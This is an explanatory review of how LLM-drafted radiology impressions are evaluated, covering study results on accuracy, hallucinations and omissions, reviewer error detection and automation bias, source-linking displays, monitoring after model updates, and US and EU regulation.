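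Having both versions summarise the same reports can reduce the number of reports needed. In the best case, the new version makes errors only on reports where the old one also does, and about 60 reports are enough for the first row of the table and just over 1,000 for the second. If the two versions' errors are unrelated, the study needs about as many reports as one group in the table, with both versions summarising each report.

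If readers find no serious errors in 200 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts. Having more readers review the same drafts doesn't lower this limit, because several opinions on one draft are not independent cases. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* raises this point about a chest X-ray study whose 8,580 ratings per group included repeated ratings of the same cases.

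### A fine-tuned model at two San Francisco hospitals

Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, fine-tuned T5 on 282,525 reports from the medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). T5 is far behind current models, but the study is still a good example of testing at a second hospital, in this case Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a public trauma centre under the same institution. The table shows ROUGE-L scores from the paper's detailed results, because the abstract swaps the labels for MRI and ultrasound.

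| Type of scan | UCSF | San Francisco General |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 46.5 | 40.7 |
| MRI | 44.2 | 37.9 |
| Ultrasound | 51.0 | 24.6 |

Ultrasound had the best score at the first hospital and the worst at the second. The published UCSF score would have misled a hospital that relied on it, even though both hospitals use structured reports that residents draft and senior radiologists finalise. However, no radiologist rated the ultrasound impressions at the second hospital, and ROUGE can't distinguish errors from differences in wording.

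In the reader study, five chest radiologists reviewed impressions for 60 chest CT reports from UCSF. They saw a generated impression for 40 reports and the specialist's original for the other 20, and could edit either. They rated the generated impressions 3.56 out of 4 for clinical accuracy and the originals 3.75. On average, they changed 12.3 words in a generated impression and 5.7 in an original. The gap was much larger for a mixed group of cases that included lung scarring and nodules, at 18.1 words against 2.5. The generated impression with the lowest accuracy rating gave the wrong pattern of lung scarring, which the radiologists thought could harm the patient's care.

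### Radiologists, a commercial system and GPT-4.1

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, asked both radiologists and the doctors who receive their reports to judge impressions. They used 200 CT reports on cancer patients from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, 50 by each of four radiologists. For each report, a commercial system from Rad AI and the general model GPT-4.1 each wrote an impression from the findings, the reason for the scan and the scanning protocol. The four radiologists judged the impressions for their own reports. Three other radiologists and three oncologists each judged a random sample of 80 of the 200 cases. None of the raters knew the source of each impression.

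The table shows the three independent radiologists' ratings, all on scales from 1 to 3. Higher ratings are better for the three quality measures and worse for the two harm measures.

| | Original impression | Rad AI | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Completeness | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Correctness | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Conciseness | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
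| Likelihood of harm | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Extent of harm | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.14 |

Both groups of radiologists clearly preferred the original and Rad AI impressions to GPT-4.1's. The oncologists had no significant preference and found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer. The radiologists seem to have disliked GPT-4.1's impressions for their length, since they rated them at least as correct as the originals. Length also weakens the blinding, because readers soon learn to recognise an impression with six points when the others have three.

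Rad AI funded the study, and current or former employees of the company helped design it and analyse the data. The company's model had trained on two to five years of reports by the same four radiologists, while GPT-4.1 received instructions but no examples. The comparison is good evidence that radiologists like a model adapted to local style, but weaker evidence for this product, because giving GPT-4.1 examples in its prompt might have removed much of the difference.

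Phadke and colleagues report no significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions for either group of radiologists, but their results do not support this. The independent radiologists rated the extent of possible harm higher for Rad AI's impressions than for the original human ones (p = 0.03). The difference is small, and one such result among dozens of comparisons may be due to chance.

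The readers' agreement on correctness was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03, compared with 0.67 for conciseness. One reason is that nearly every impression got top marks for correctness, which left few low ratings for the readers to agree on. The readers also had no training before the study, because Phadke and colleagues wanted their unprompted opinions. The study did not count unsupported statements and omissions, and a three-point rating on which almost every impression scores well can't replace that count.

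### Two readers who disagreed about hallucinations

In the November 2026 study by Paschali and colleagues, a program altered the text of impressions, and six models then rewrote them for patients. GPT-5 checked these summaries for hallucinations, counting any new finding, description or recommendation as one. The ranges cover two prompts.

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination after terms were swapped |
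|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35–36% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 41–42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61–66% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 61–71% |

The paper's main text does not give the rate for the sixth model, Llama 3.3. When the program deleted statements instead of swapping terms, GPT-5-mini's rate fell to 14–18%.

Two radiology residents then judged 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries. Paschali and colleagues chose this number to estimate percentages to within about 10 points. The residents agreed least about hallucinations, with a macro F1 of 0.46. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the answers "yes" and "no", so two readers who answered at random but said "yes" as often as each other would score about 0.5. The written definitions they used evidently did not make clear whether, for example, a sentence advising the patient to talk to a doctor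 counts as a hallucination.

At least two of the three assessors (two residents and GPT-5) found a hallucination in 66 of the 105 summaries, or 63%. That is more than twice the rate GPT-5 alone found for the same model and prompt. The paper does not explain the gap. The residents may have applied a stricter rule than GPT-5, in which case the rates in the table are too low by the residents' standard.

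Paschali and colleagues also sorted the 100 hallucinations in those 66 summaries. Unsupported advice on follow-up accounted for 45, added reasoning for 15, added expressions of confidence for 12 and added details for 11. Only two were invented diseases. Advice to see a doctor is often harmless in a letter to a patient, but a recommendation for another scan in an impression can lead a colleague to order it.

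### Omissions in restructured reports

*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, from October 2026, describes an easier task, in which the open model gpt-oss-120B copied the content of German reports into the fields of a template. Five residents corrected the result field by field and found unsupported content in 5 of 513 radiography reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as 0.4% or as high as 2.3% for radiography, and as low as 0.7% or as high as 3.2% for CT.

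A senior radiologist then looked at the 50 reports of each type that differed most from their corrected versions. Among the radiography reports, the main error was incomplete transcription in 31, wrong or misplaced content in 16, and a hallucination in 1. The corresponding counts for CT were 32, 13, and 3. A study that counted only hallucinations would have missed most of these errors. An omission in a template leaves a field marked "not mentioned", but a free-text impression gives no sign that anything is missing.

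All 11 reports with unsupported content were among the 30% that differed most from their corrected versions. The researchers therefore suggest using similarity to the source report to decide which outputs a person should review. But they measured similarity to the corrected version, which doesn't exist until someone has reviewed the output. Correcting an invented statement also automatically lowers that similarity, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice.

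### Why error rates from different studies can't be compared

The hallucination rates of gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5-mini differ twentyfold but aren't directly comparable, because gpt-oss-120B copied text into fields while GPT-5-mini rewrote altered text for patients.

| Study | Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* | Copying reports into templates | Reports with unsupported content | 1.0–1.5% |
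| Asgari and colleagues | Writing notes from consultations | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Paschali and colleagues | Rewriting altered impressions for patients | Summaries with any new content, for the best model | 28–30% |

The same result can give a much higher error rate when reported per note than per sentence. The notes that Asgari and colleagues checked had about 29 sentences each. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are spread at random, about 35% of the notes contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹).

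Studies also differ in how they define an error, how strict their readers are and how difficult the reports are. A hospital can reliably compare two summarisers only if the same readers judge both on the same reports under the same rules.

### What the signing radiologist has to check

The radiologist who signs the report has usually just looked at the images and dictated the findings, and so knows things that no program working from text can know. A careful review of the draft has four parts:

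1. Compare each statement with the findings, including the side, the severity, the degree of certainty and any change since an earlier scan.
2. Go back through the findings and look for anything important that the draft leaves out.
3. Make sure that the draft answers the referring doctor's question.
4. Delete any telephone call that did not take place and any follow-up advice that the radiologist would not give.

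The second part is the easiest to skip, because a fluent draft doesn't prompt the reader to think about what is missing.

All this takes time, which reduces the benefit of the draft. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a small study outside radiology, doctors changed only an estimated 8.3% of the text in 24 drafts but did not feel they had saved time. They were responsible for the result, so they had to check all of it. Impressions are short, so a drafted impression also saves less typing than a drafted report would. Serapio and colleagues measured how long radiologists spent editing drafts but not how long they would have taken to write the impressions themselves, so their study can't show whether the model saved time.

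### Whether reviewers notice the errors

Radiologists miss some errors even when they are looking for them. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 reports in which researchers had planted mistakes, such as omissions and naming the wrong side of the body. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, a group of attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. A radiologist with many patients waiting will probably catch fewer.

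Reviewers may also trust the program too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The clearest evidence comes from mammogram reading. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists received suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
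|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect on impressions is probably smaller, because a radiologist can check a statement about the left lung by rereading one sentence, whereas rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement. But the experiment shows that experience alone is not enough protection.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested drafts of complete reports in more realistic conditions. Three readers with access to the images wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard normal template or from a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 had inserted one to three errors into half of the drafts. With a draft, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the average number of significant errors in the final report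 fell from 0.38 to 0.27.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from 59 reports, with about eight errors in one group and eleven in the other, so the study could easily have missed a real increase in errors. The time saved also varied, and one reader took longer on average with drafts than without. Several of the researchers work for a2z Radiology AI, and one is a co-founder. Hospitals most need to know how many errors radiologists leave in drafted impressions, but no comparable experiment seems to have measured this.

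### Linking statements to their sources and flagging doubtful ones

A reviewer can work faster if the program shows where each statement comes from. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that drafts keep a record of their sources, that the software flag unsupported claims, and that the text stay editable until the radiologist signs it. In the chest X-ray example, clicking "resolution of small left-side pleural effusion" would highlight the sentence in the findings about the effusion. The program would mark the word "small" because it has no source.

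A radiologist can check a linked statement in seconds, but links from the draft to the findings don't reveal what the draft omits. The program should therefore also highlight the sentences in the findings that no part of the draft refers to. Most of them will be normal or trivial, but a new pneumothorax among them would stand out.

The only direct evidence on such a display comes from reports generated from images. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, a radiologist reviewed 100 generated chest X-ray reports twice, two weeks apart, and could see the model's reasoning steps only the second time. The number of reports flagged for significant errors rose from 8 to 11, and the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The radiologist had already seen every case, so some of the increase in flagged reports may have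 come from the second look rather than the display. The extra time may be acceptable for a complete report but not for a two-line impression. Links to sentences should be quicker to use than a chain of reasoning, though nobody appears to have tested this on impressions.

Flags have to be rare enough that radiologists still read them. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested a way to reduce them on 1,000 existing reports. A single prompt flagged 192 reports for human review. Adding one step to extract the relevant text and another to check each suspected error reduced this to 88. The share of real errors among the flags more than doubled, and the number of errors detected did not fall. The cost per 1,000 reports fell from $9.72 to $5.58.

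The lack of a flag can also mislead radiologists. In advice based on a study of mammography, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) warns that the riskiest situation may be when an AI system flags nothing, because radiologists then search less carefully. A program for impressions should therefore not mark unflagged statements as verified or colour them green.

### Monitoring after the model changes

A summariser can change without any action by the hospital, because a vendor may update the model and keep the same name. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note this about one of the models they tested in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*. A new prompt, ontology release or set of retrieved examples can also alter the drafts. The hospital should record the version of each component with every draft, and ask the vendor for a version that stays fixed where one exists.

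Routine sampling is too slow to detect a small decline. To notice that serious errors have doubled from 1% to 2% of drafts, a hospital would need readers to check about 2,300 drafts from before an update and as many from after it. A fixed set of difficult test reports is more practical. It might include reports that mention both sides of the body, findings marked "possible", unusual findings inside otherwise standard text, and procedures that doctors planned but did not carry out. Staff know the right answers, so they can run the set after each update and read only the drafts that changed.

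Radiologists' edits to the drafts are another useful source of evidence about errors, and the hospital already collects them. A sudden rise in left-right corrections or deleted recommendations would be a warning. A fall in edits is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped reading them closely. Occasional independent audits of signed reports can show which.

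### Regulation in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, lists four conditions that software must meet to fall outside this regulation:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain other signals.
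- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A summariser that receives only the radiologist's text can meet the first condition, but a system that writes reports from images can't. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also concludes that software that analyses images to make diagnostic recommendations remains subject to FDA oversight. Linking each statement to its source sentence would help a summariser meet the fourth condition.

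AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes an example from the guidance that is very close to an impression writer. The software analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional then reviews, revises and finalises the text. In a webinar, FDA described a policy of enforcement discretion for software that offers a single clinically appropriate output and meets all the other conditions. The agency does not currently intend to enforce the device requirements for such software, which may include impression writers. However, the guidance is not binding, and it leaves much of the checking to the hospital.

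Systems that do count as devices may face new rules. FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026 on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale. The discussion paper itself creates no obligations. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, it would base requirements on how much a device's output matters clinically and how independently the device acts. Monitoring might have to cover the underlying general model as well as the manufacturer's product. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency recognises changes to prompts, retrieval and safeguards as ways a device can evolve.

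In the European Union, software counts as a medical device if its developer intends it for a medical purpose. Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation generally places such software in class IIa or higher when doctors use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Devices in these classes need an assessment by an outside body. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI systems in these devices as high-risk and requires human oversight and monitoring after sale, among other things. The European Commission has since proposed changes to both laws, so a new summariser's class and deadlines depend on the version in force when it reaches the market.
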